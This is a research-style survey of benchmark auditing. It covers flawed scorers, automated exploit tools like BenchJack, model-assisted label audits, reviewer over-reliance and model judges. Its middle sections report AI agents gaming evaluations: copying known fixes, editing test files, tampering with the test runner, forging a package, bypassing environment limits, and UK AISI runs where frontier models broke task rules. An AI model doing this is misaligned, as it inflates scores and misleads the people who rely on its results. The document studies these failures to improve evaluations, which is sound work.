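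Few teams can read thousands of long transcripts, so CAISI uses models to select the ones that people should check. It deliberately starts with criteria that are too broad, which might flag every internet search, and narrows them as people reject false alarms. The models became more reliable once CAISI gave them each task's intended solution, because they could use it to check whether an unusual answer was a shortcut. CAISI also used cases that the models classified differently to find unclear rules.

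Reading transcripts can also reveal differences in how evaluators run a benchmark. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access. It learned from other groups' published transcripts, not from the benchmark's documentation, that they had been running it without internet access.

### Checklists applied by hand

Transcripts show only the exploits that some model has already tried. With a checklist, people can look for flaws before any model finds them.

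Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on 17 popular agent benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience. It covers whether a task requires the ability it is supposed to test, whether a pass means the agent did the task, and whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses. The researchers applied it to ten benchmarks, giving one point for each item a benchmark satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the flaws they found. Seven had problems with their tasks, seven with their scoring, and all ten with their reporting. The researchers also used the checklist to repair an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web software.

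| Benchmark | Flaw | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the tests | A score of 100% was possible without solving anything |
| τ-bench, airline tasks | The scorer accepted inaction, or every possible answer at once | A score of 40% was possible without understanding the task |
| CVE-Bench | The scorer counted some attacks that hadn't worked as intended | 33 points too high |
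| KernelBench | The tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or layout | 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unvalidated model judge | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites had changed since the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

These figures measure different things. The SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures are scores an agent could get by using the flaw, whether or not any real system had done so. The errors for CVE-Bench, KernelBench and OSWorld come from the results of real agents. OSWorld's flaw made 13 of the 46 browser tasks unfairly hard, so it isn't an exploit.

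Researchers found one of CVE-Bench's loopholes because agents kept succeeding at a particular attack. The agents were supposed to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, but they could contact the server directly. After the researchers closed that route, the agents' success rate fell by 10 percentage points.

### An agent that does nothing

One of the easiest checks is to run an agent that does nothing and see whether it scores above zero. Zhu and colleagues found this way that τ-bench accepts empty responses, because its scorer counts an unchanged database as a correct refusal. The flaw affects 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Wang and colleagues include an empty-response run in their 30-question checklist and treat any score above zero as a flaw.

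Other simple baselines can reveal other flaws. An agent that copies the whole τ-bench database into its answer passes a further 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, because the scorer only checks whether the answer contains specific text. The classifier that labelled SNLI's sentence pairs from only one sentence of each was also a simple baseline.

If an agent that does nothing scores zero, that rules out only the crudest flaws in a benchmark. After the repair of SWE-Bench Pro, an empty patch failed all 642 tasks, which is reassuring about the tests. But this check can't reveal exploits that require the agent to act. Under the original grading setup, Dan and colleagues could get full marks with a script that changed none of the project's code and interfered with the software that ran the tests.

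### Automated attacks

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. It works in three stages:

1. It maps how the benchmark runs and scores a task, and where the scorer reads something that the tested agent controls.
2. It searches for flaws in the eight classes, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools, and records where each one is and which tasks it affects.
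3. It writes an exploit and keeps revising it to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks.

An exploit has to run through the benchmark's official scoring program and use only the information and actions available to a model during a test. Anyone can then confirm the flaw by running the exploit, whereas a written report of a suspected flaw might be mistaken.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten well-known agent benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Many flaws in individual tasks barely raised the score, while one flaw in the shared scoring setup could let an agent pass nearly every task.

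The researchers then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks, and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. One round of repair cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half only on AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. Three rounds brought that share below 10% on these four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to designs that don't properly separate the agent from the scorer, a flaw that patching the code can't fix.

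The results for the four benchmarks are encouraging, but the researchers chose these benchmarks because the first repairs had worked best on them. A share of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits, and a stronger attacker might find some. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models try to write patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would pass the tests without solving the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%, counting any passing patch that behaved differently from the original fix.

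Automated attackers also report exploits that aren't real. When Rajan didn't show Sonnet 5.5 any of the original fix, 31% of the passing patches it offered as exploits were that fix. The model labelled one of them "minimal true fix". A program that only checked whether the tests passed would have counted these fixes as exploits.

A repair can also fail by rejecting honest solutions. Rajan had a model write tests to block exploits, and 61.9% of the tests also rejected the original fix. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a repair method that checks whether legitimate solutions still pass, then tests the repaired scorer against agents stronger than those used in the repair. According to Rajan, the method cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

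It is probably easier to separate the agent from the scorer at the start. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, tested its scorers during development by attacking them. Its scorer rebuilds each program from the agent's source code and runs it under an account that can't write to the file holding the score. Some tasks also use altered versions of public tests, so an agent can't pass by storing the published answers.

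### Do models use these exploits unprompted?

An exploit built by BenchJack isn't evidence that any published score depended on it. BenchJack is designed to cheat, whereas evaluators normally tell a model to do the task.

Some evidence supports this objection. CAISI searched its old transcripts, had people confirm each case, and found that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 copied from newer versions of the code twice, and o4-mini passed the tests for five tasks with code that didn't properly fix the problem. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles whose answers are secret strings, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the string, and none succeeded. Several models edited SWE-bench's test files, but this had no effect because the scorer restores them.

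Developers sometimes find little cheating by their own models. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that all four of its agent benchmarks were vulnerable, but that Poolside found no significant cheating by its models when it checked with a model judge and manual review. However, Poolside had already removed the leaked commit histories, which gave its models fewer chances to cheat.

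Rajan used a model to review 1,344 passing patches from DeepSWE's leaderboard and judged 12 wrong (less than 1%). A direct attack, though, had found exploitable tests in 9 of 112 tasks. TestJack rejected 34.4% of the passing attempts it examined across five benchmarks, so the two reviews probably differed in what they counted as wrong as well as in their samples. Neither figure measures how many of the wrong patches were attempts to game the tests.

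Rajan also found that 134 published systems passed exploitable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap seems to come from how exploitable tasks are defined, rather than from widespread cheating. An exploitable task is by definition one whose tests a model can pass, while some of the other tasks have tests that hardly anything passes. When Rajan allowed for this, a modest difference remained.

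The 2026 figures for newer models are less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models security tasks with explicit rules and an intended route to the solution, as The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes. It counted an action as cheating if the model took a shortcut that was forbidden or outside the task's scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model:

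| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The tactics included searching the web for answers, bypassing the test environment's limits and attacking systems that were not the target. The rates measure how often models broke the rules, but not how many tasks they passed by doing so.

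Cursor's 63% is much higher, probably because the fixes were easy to find online and Opus could search for them with ordinary tools. So the objection is stronger for some exploits than for others. Models often copy answers they can access, but there is much less evidence that published scores came from tampering with the scorer. Tampering does happen, though, and poor isolation or trust in the agent's output was among the main flaws on six of BenchJack's ten benchmarks. When Dan and colleagues cut off the internet, a few agents forged a software package they couldn't download. Their work passed in the environment they had altered and failed in a fresh copy.

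Copying can also change which model scores higher. In Cursor's runs on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of the benchmark with several programming languages, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points with open access and trailed it by 4.5 points without open access. The size of such gaps also depends on the instructions. Jain reports that models tried to cheat more when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

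*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures agents' tendency to take shortcuts in a more controlled way. It plants a folder containing the solution and the tests in each of 89 tasks, and software records whether the agent uses it. Varying the instructions can show whether a general warning or an explicit ban makes a difference. This method avoids arguments about whether an agent used the shortcut, but a planted folder may be easier to find than the flaws in ordinary benchmarks.

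### When is a shortcut cheating?

Software can record that an agent visited a website, but people have to decide whether it was allowed to. In SWE-bench, the agent is supposed to be working at a time when no fix for the bug exists, so using an existing fix makes the test less realistic, even though a programmer who found one would normally use it. Jain accepts that in other tests, open access may be part of the task.

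Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* has a rule for Terminal-Bench: "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." An agent may install packages, read documentation and even search for the solution, as long as it fails to find it and works out the answer itself. It gets no credit if it retrieves the reference solution, even if it rewrites the solution or also does real work. A model applies the rule to every passing attempt, using instructions that people wrote.

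CAISI had to settle a harder case on CVE-Bench, where GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by using a particular security hole but instead sent it endless random data until the server stopped responding. The instructions hadn't said that the agent must use the security hole, but CAISI still counted this as an unintended solution and added that rule. It also relaxed a rule against looking up further information about the security hole, because human researchers would normally download the program's source code and study it.

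People also have to decide whether a repair changes what the benchmark measures. For this reason, Dan and colleagues refused to weaken a test to match its instruction. Cutting off internet access also changes what a benchmark measures, since the score no longer reflects how well a model uses outside information. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but lets agents install packages and visit approved sites in its security tests, where it had seen more legitimate uses of the web.

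The do-nothing agent's success on τ-bench poses the same problem. Deleting the tasks that call for a refusal would stop the benchmark from testing whether an agent applies the airline's rules when a customer wants to break them. Requiring the agent to explain its refusal would keep that test, but somebody would have to decide which explanations are good enough.

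## How much of an audit can AI do?

Models have done part of the work in many recent audits. They flagged FrontierMath's errors before people reviewed them, and they picked out the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that engineers then examined. Audits differ in what they leave for people to do. BenchGuard, a program that Tu and colleagues built for agent benchmarks, lists suspected defects for an expert to judge. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2026) used a model to recompute a medical benchmark's answers and asked physicians about the most disputed ones. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) tried to find errors in database benchmarks without an expert.

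### Cross-checking the parts of a task

BenchGuard gives a model the instruction, the reference solution, the scoring script and a description of the environment. The model works through six steps in a single response, without running any code:

1. Work out from the instruction what output the task asks for.
2. Trace the reference solution line by line, and check that it uses the right data and method.
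3. Trace the scoring script, and check that it measures what the instruction asks for and accepts other valid forms of the answer.
4. Look for essential information that the instruction leaves out. A column name that an agent could look up doesn't count, but an unstated choice of statistical method does.
5. Check the environment for missing software, wrong file paths and similar problems.
6. Merge findings that a single fix would resolve, split those that need separate fixes, and write the report.

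This order helps in cases like ScienceAgentBench's heart-recording task, where the instruction names one file but the reference solution opens another. The model notes the named file in step 1 and sees the other in step 2. Someone who read only the solution would see a reasonable analysis of a heart recording. When Tu and colleagues also supplied an agent's attempt at the task, all five models they tried found the mismatch.

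The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the defects that BenchGuard found in the 102 tasks. The five models together found 11 of the 12 from the task files alone, and all 12 with the agents' programs as extra evidence. These results don't give a detection rate, because the 12 came from BenchGuard's own audit and nobody knows how many defects it missed. If it missed another 12, its detection rate would be 50%.

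BIXBench, a set of bioinformatics tasks, provides a better test. Experts had independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues broke those revisions down into 24 separate issues. For 20 of the 24 (83.3%), at least one of the five models identified the issue exactly. With so few issues, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 93%. The best single model found 13, and a majority of the models agreed on only 11.

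The price of counting every model's findings was a large number of false alarms. The five models produced 383 findings, of which 272 matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues sorted these by hand:

| Kind of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| General complaint about scoring, with no evidence of a wrong mark | 112 |
| Objection to a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the task already supplied | 44 |
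| Valid clarification that wouldn't affect scores | 44 |
| Apparent contradiction that could change the answer | 24 |

The last 24 findings involved only five tasks, because several models had reported the same problems. In one of these tasks, the reference solution dropped two samples, although the instruction didn't mention doing so. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not. Still, about two thirds of the 383 findings were false alarms or had no effect on scoring.

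BenchGuard also gives each finding a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is the model's own guess, and labels findings at 0.8 or above "Confirmed" even though no person has confirmed them. Tu and colleagues warn that the scores aren't calibrated, so the share of findings scored 0.8 that are real may not be 80%. A maintainer can use the scores to decide which findings to read first, but still needs to read a finding before changing the benchmark in response.

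### Recomputing the answers

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and calculate a standard medical score, such as a measure of kidney function. Its creators had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from the notes, and wrote scripts to turn those facts into answers. Ye and colleagues audited the 1,047 test items in three phases:

1. **Audit.** Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, examined each original answer and how the creators had derived it. The model did this five times per item and flagged the item if at least four runs objected. It flagged 279 items (26.6%).
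2. **Recomputation.** The same model, shown only the notes and the question, calculated the score itself or declared it impossible to calculate. When at least four of five runs agreed (or three, with a fourth very close), the item got a new answer. This gave 887 new answers, of which 286 conflicted with the originals. In 220 cases the two differed by more than 5%, and in 66 the model found that the notes didn't allow an answer.
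3. **Adjudication.** Three physicians took 50 of the most disputed items, one physician per item, and calculated the scores without seeing either answer.

Some of the original errors were clear-cut. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one patient's notes and recorded a physiologically impossible value. One script counted part of a coma score twice. Another item applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

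The physicians agreed with the new answer on 37 of the 50 items (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%). The new answers were clearly better, but automatically replacing every disputed answer would also have introduced errors, since the model was wrong on 13 of the 50.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27.3% of the original answers, the share that conflicted with the new ones, were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. The physicians' results suggest a somewhat lower figure for these items. If physicians would side with the original answer in 20% of all 286 conflicts, about 229 original answers were wrong, or 22% of the test. Errors among the 160 items that got no new answer could raise the total above 27%. The audit phase gave a similar result, but this is weak confirmation because the same model did both phases and could have misread a scoring rule the same way each time.

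Labels also affect the models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding the first for matching the original answers and the second for matching the new ones. Late in training, the first averaged 38.4% on the physicians' 50 items and the second 51.9%, a gap of 13.5 percentage points. The gap was unusually large there because the two sets of answers differed most on those items. It was 8.7 points on the 887 relabelled items, scored against the new answers, and about one point on related medical tests.

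### Auditing without an expert

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can turn an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from databases. The model's query usually counts as correct if it returns the same data as the reference query. Spider and BIRD are two of the most widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues first have four models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each write a query for every question. If the models agree with one another but not with the reference, the reference is suspect. Their system, SALUS, then tries to learn, without human labels, when to believe the models. It applies 44 simple rules to each reference query, and each rule votes "correct" or "incorrect" or abstains. One rule, for example, checks that the query for a "how many" question counts something. A statistical model estimates each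 rule's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the rules, much as Dawid and Skene's method does for annotators. SALUS then uses the 500 tasks it is most confident about to learn which model to trust on which kind of query.

To test this, two doctoral students independently checked 200 random BIRD tasks, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found 68 faulty tasks (34%). The published precision and recall imply that SALUS caught 62 of these and wrongly flagged 15 of the 132 sound tasks. A simple majority vote of the four models would have caught 60 and wrongly flagged 25, so SALUS's extra steps mainly reduce false alarms.

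The F1 score on this sample is 0.86. Zhou and colleagues' headline score is 0.92, but they measured it on a set to which they had added known errors, so more than half of its tasks were faulty. High precision is easier to achieve when faults are that common, so 0.86 is the better guide to performance on the whole benchmark.

Other error counts for these benchmarks vary widely. Zhou and colleagues cite a team that found errors by hand in 50.1% of BIRD's development set and 37.7% of Spider's test set, and another project that found errors in only 6.9% of the BIRD tasks it examined. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of a 498-task subset of BIRD and 62.8% of 121 tasks from a version of Spider 2.0, Spider's harder successor. In that audit, a model called SAR-Agent ran test queries on the database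 and wrote a report on each task, and people made the final decisions. Some of the variation comes from different definitions of an error, such as whether an ambiguous question counts as one.

SALUS's own estimates are about 37% for the current BIRD development set and 27% for Spider's. Zhou and colleagues had to correct the share of flagged tasks for missed errors and false alarms, using the method of Rogan and Gladen. For BIRD, SALUS flagged 37.2% of tasks, caught 86% of faulty ones and wrongly flagged 9% of sound ones, which gives

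$$\frac{0.372 - 0.09}{0.86 - 0.09} \approx 0.37$$

The 86% and 9% figures come from people checking 200 tasks. SALUS can flag tasks without an expert, but its developers needed experts to learn how reliable the flags were.

Human review alone had not removed the errors either. BIRD's maintainers released an update in November 2025, after a review led by five doctoral students and engineers from industry. The update left 47 of the 68 errors in the random sample unchanged. SALUS's published scores on the updated version imply that 69 of the same 200 tasks were faulty, one more than before. Some of the 21 changed tasks may still have been wrong, and the update may have introduced new errors.

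Errors on this scale can easily affect rankings, since only one to three points separate BIRD's leading systems. Jin and colleagues corrected a random 100 tasks and retested 16 systems. One, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order. Before correction, the ranking on the same 100 tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full set, so the small sample doesn't explain the change.

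### What the person adds

Someone has to dismiss the false alarms and repair the real faults. Repair is much harder to automate than detection. SALUS flagged 127 of 134 incorrect reference queries in Zhou and colleagues' test set, but it proposed corrections for only 75 of them, and 59 of those returned the same data as the human correction. When a question is ambiguous, a person has to decide what it should mean before a new query can fix the fault.

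Experts can also recognise that a question has no single answer. In Ye and colleagues' audit, physicians noted that many notes covered weeks or months of treatment, but the question didn't say whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Official rules also differ. To compare opioid doses, doctors convert them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Older US guidance multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while current guidance multiplies them by 4.7. For a patient on 80 mg, these give 960 mg and 376 mg, and some states still use the older rule. A model could use either rule in all five runs, and its consistency would look like evidence that the answer was right.

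One expert judgement can also lead to corrections in many items. When a physician disagreed with the model, Ye and colleagues looked for a systematic mistake in the model's reasoning. If they found one, they corrected other items that had the same question.

Humans don't always have the expert knowledge an audit needs, though. In one BIRD task about pupils in grades 1 through 12, the annotators treated that range as "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. Experts can also make unnecessary revisions. A BIXBench reviewer added an instruction to report a difference as a decimal, although the scorer already accepted percentages. The two doctoral students who checked SALUS disagreed on about 41 of 298 tasks.

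The strongest reason to keep people involved is that models can all miss the same fault. To illustrate the value of agreement, Zhou and colleagues calculate that if four models are each right 65% of the time and err independently, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.35⁴, or 1.5%. But Kohli's nine judges were unanimously wrong far more often than independence would predict, and SALUS has the same weakness. One BIRD question asked how many posts users had created on a certain day, and two tables in the database gave different numbers. If the models and the reference query all use the same table, their results agree and the fault goes undetected. SALUS caught only four of the seven faults of this kind, compared with 95% of ordinary query errors. SAR-Agent, which investigates the data directly, caught five of the seven. Seven faults are too few to show which method is better, but adding more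 models that answer the question in the same way is unlikely to help much.

### Do reviewers follow the model?

Human review of a model's verdicts is useful only if reviewers sometimes overrule them. In Jin and colleagues' audit, reviewers read SAR-Agent's reports and upheld 83% of its flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider 2.0. If seeing the reports made reviewers more likely to agree, these figures are too high, and so are the audit's error rates. A separate hand count put BIRD's error rate at 50.1%, which suggests any such effect was modest, but the audit had no blind reviewers for comparison.

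Experiments outside benchmark auditing show that seeing an AI's suggestions first can greatly change people's judgments. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowd workers sort 200 quotations from community discussions into themes, with five workers per quotation. Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. The suggestions didn't make the workers any faster. Using the assisted labels as the answer key would raise GPT-4's F1 score from 0.47 to 0.79 with no change in the model. Agreement among reviewers would also look better, since all five workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the software had already highlighted them.

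Those themes were open to interpretation, but wrong AI suggestions can also sway people on matters of fact. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. In 12 of the 40 cases, they saw a deliberately wrong suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. In a related study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice reduced accuracy whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person, so a reviewer who sees a colleague's verdict first may be just as vulnerable.

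A model's help can still be useful. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts did better overall with the AI, although about 7% of the time they abandoned a correct judgement for its wrong one. They relied on the AI more when they were under time pressure or had less experience.

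How well people catch an AI's errors also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. They caught 82% of simple copying errors, such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the low figure may reflect the difficulty of the rules as much as trust in the AI. Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, and a bonus for the best performers made no difference. When people had to supply the right value themselves, they corrected fewer suggestions, but their accuracy didn't fall, because they also made fewer unnecessary corrections.

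There is evidence that specialists usually do better than this. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with signs of over-reliance on AI and four without. In those four, experts were doing tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The radiologists are a clear exception, so expertise alone isn't enough of a safeguard.

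A better safeguard is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. By contrast, the model's explanations helped only when checking its answer was easy compared with solving the task. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling text in several languages, reveals the model's labels only after annotators have recorded their own. The physicians who checked MedCalc-Bench worked blind, and OpenAI's engineers judged SWE-Bench Pro tasks before seeing the automated analysis.

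Blind review takes longer because the reviewer has to solve the item, and it is more necessary for some faults than others. BenchGuard cites the lines that contradict each other, so a reviewer can check a wrong file name in seconds. But to check a disputed medical score, the reviewer may have to work through the patient's notes anyway, and a plausible explanation from the model could lead them to repeat the model's mistake.

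Hiding the verdict on flagged items doesn't protect against faults that the model never flags. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users of automated systems tend to overlook problems the system hasn't pointed out. Jin and colleagues' procedure for building new benchmarks accepts any item that SAR-Agent passes, without further review. In Zhou and colleagues' test, SAR-Agent missed 28 of 166 errors, all of which would have stayed in the benchmark under that procedure.

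Models, like people, can be swayed by an earlier verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false verdict could change a model judge's decision even when the judge could inspect the evidence. Suppressing this effect also removed some helpful corrections. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the original answers from the model during recomputation.

### What audits cost

Automated checks cost a tiny fraction of what experts do. The human costs below assume $100 an hour, roughly what the GPQA team paid.

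| Work on one item | Cost |
|---|---|
| SALUS with cheaper, mostly older models | $0.004 |
| SALUS with leading models | $0.03 |
| SAR-Agent | $0.07 |
| BenchGuard with five models | $0.29 |
| Two experts each answering a GPQA question | about $50 |
| An engineer reviewing a flagged SWE-Bench Pro task | about $200 |

The SALUS and SAR-Agent figures come from Zhou and colleagues, who ran both on 50 BIRD tasks. With the cheaper models, SALUS was about as accurate as SAR-Agent. None of the automated figures include the time people spend on the results, and that time can easily cost more than the models.

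Tu and colleagues report that sorting the 272 unmatched BIXBench findings took less than an hour, or about 13 seconds each. They could work this fast because most of the findings were obviously unimportant. At $100 an hour, this comes to $2 per task, about seven times the cost of running the five models. Deciding whether a plausible finding is a real defect, and how to repair it, would take far longer.

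The difference is even larger on BIRD. SALUS can check all 1,534 development tasks for about $51, and it flagged 571 of them in the updated version. If an expert spent ten minutes on each task, reviewing the flagged ones would take about 95 hours and cost $9,500, while reviewing all of them would take 256 hours and cost $25,600. The automated audit would therefore save more than 60% of the expert's time, but the expert's review would still make up over 99% of the total cost.

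## What is lost when a model grades in place of an expert?

An audit happens once, but every response of every new model needs a grade. Twenty models that each answer 500 open-ended questions produce 10,000 responses, and an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need almost 1,700 hours. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business executives' decision problems, relied on human evaluators and explains that a second group would give somewhat different scores and that the organisers lose access to the first group over time. A model judge can grade 10,000 responses in hours, and it can grade new ones next year with the same instructions.

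### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a response and some material for assessing it, and returns a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes this as

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

where *x* is the response, *C* is the material supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. *C* usually includes the question and the grading criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. The reference answer makes a great difference. With one, the judge only has to recognise that two wordings mean the same thing. Without one, it has to know what a good answer would be.

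*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two main ways of using a model judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers to a question or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, and twenty models already make 190 pairs. Single-answer grading requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when a newer model replaces the judge.

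A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4 graded on a ten-point scale, but its scores distinguished only three levels of quality as judged by people. It also cites the best-known result in favour of model judges, a 2023 finding that GPT-4 agreed with human graders more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other.

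### The case against replacement

Anyone who replaces an expert grader with a model assumes that the judge won't make the same mistakes as the models it grades. Dietz disputes this in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), and compares the practice to a fifth-grader grading their own essays. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 answers wrong, and a judge without an answer key recognises every error except those it would make itself. If it shares 12 of the first model's errors and 4 of the second's, it scores them 92% and 84%, so the model that more closely resembles the judge scores eight points higher even though the two are equally accurate.

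Dietz seems to go too far in holding that circularity makes such an evaluation invalid however good the judge is. A judge with a reliable reference answer has much less opportunity to repeat a model's mistake, and a better judge should have fewer mistakes in common with the model. But using several judges doesn't fully solve the problem, since all nine of Kohli's models agreed on many wrong labels.

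A model judge may also reward a familiar style. In Dietz's words, its scores can confuse "sounds like what an LLM would write" with meeting the user's need. It can also mark down a good answer for not looking like the reference. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) used a model judge to compare AI-written proofs with human ones. The judge reported a missing case in three of the AI proofs because the human author had covered an extra case that the theorem didn't ask for. Two of the paper's authors, both with mathematical training, reviewed the reported errors and ruled that the three proofs were correct.

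*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) questions whether agreement with human graders, the usual defence of model judges, is good evidence for using them. It identifies four assumptions behind their use: that they can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale and save money. Researchers have mostly supported the first by showing that a judge's scores correlate with human ones, but this shows that the judge is measuring the right thing only if the human graders were measuring it too.

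Chehbouni and colleagues' main example is SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to validate model judges. To rate fluency, the original annotators received a definition, saw five summaries at a time and scored each from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that tested judges on these ratings, one gave the judge the original definition, one gave it a new definition and one gave it none. The judges saw one or two summaries at a time, and some used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. A high correlation between the human and model ratings is hard to interpret because the people and the models were doing different tasks. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges often apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and that judges confuse separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

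This objection applies to human graders as well. If the human ratings are poor, a judge's disagreement with them doesn't prove that the judge is bad, and a benchmark scored by the same people would be no more valid. The objection is a better argument for improving human labels than for keeping models out of grading. But it does mean that agreement with people isn't enough to show that a judge is valid. A follow-up paper, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), lists 45 questions for anyone who uses a model judge, including how they validated their criteria, whether they tested hard cases and what harm a wrong result could do.

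### Judges that agree with people as well as people do

Recent studies have repeated the 2023 comparison with written criteria and more careful human labelling. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. Two model judges decided whether each response was a refusal, and three people independently labelled 1,000 of them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a user disputes their answer. One expert labelled 320 replies, and a second labelled 100 of those. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance.

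| What the grader decided | Judge and people | People and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refused (SciIntBench) | 0.86 and 0.87 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Whether the reply apologised (Alnasser) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Whether the model kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim (Alnasser) | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| All four main questions together (Alnasser) | 0.67 | 0.58 |

On these figures, the judges could replace one of the human labellers with little loss. SciIntBench also found little sign that judges favoured their own developer's models. GPT-5.5 recorded refusals by OpenAI's models about one percentage point more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. This check can't reveal a preference that the two judges share, but their agreement with people makes a large one unlikely.

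The comparison slightly favours the judges. Meguimtsop and colleagues compared the judges with the consensus of three people, which contains fewer mistakes than any one person's labels, but compared the people with one another. Alnasser and colleagues' two columns come from different samples. They also report a result much less favourable to the judge. The two experts agreed about what had happened to the claim in 69 of the 100 replies they both labelled, and the judge matched them on only 31 of those 69 (44.9%). When the researchers merged the four options into "kept" and "dropped", the match rate rose to 85.2%.

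The 44.9% is hard to reconcile with the judge's 70.9% agreement with the first expert over all 320 replies. Even if the judge had agreed with that expert on all 31 replies where the two people differed, it would have matched the expert on only 62 of the 100 shared replies. To reach 70.9% overall, it must have matched on at least 75% of the other 220. Either the shared sample was unusually difficult for the judge or one of the figures is wrong.

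A model judge can also agree with experts as often as they agree with each other, yet make different kinds of error. Experts' lapses of attention affect all models alike, but a judge that accepts invented citations as real favours the models that invent the most.

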